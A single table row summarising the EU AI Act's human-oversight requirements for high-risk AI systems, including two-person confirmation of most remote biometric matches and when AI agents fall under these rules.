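| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No credential, but high-risk systems need human oversight | People must oversee the system, and two must confirm most remote biometric matches | Oversight throughout use | Only if the agent is part of a high-risk system |
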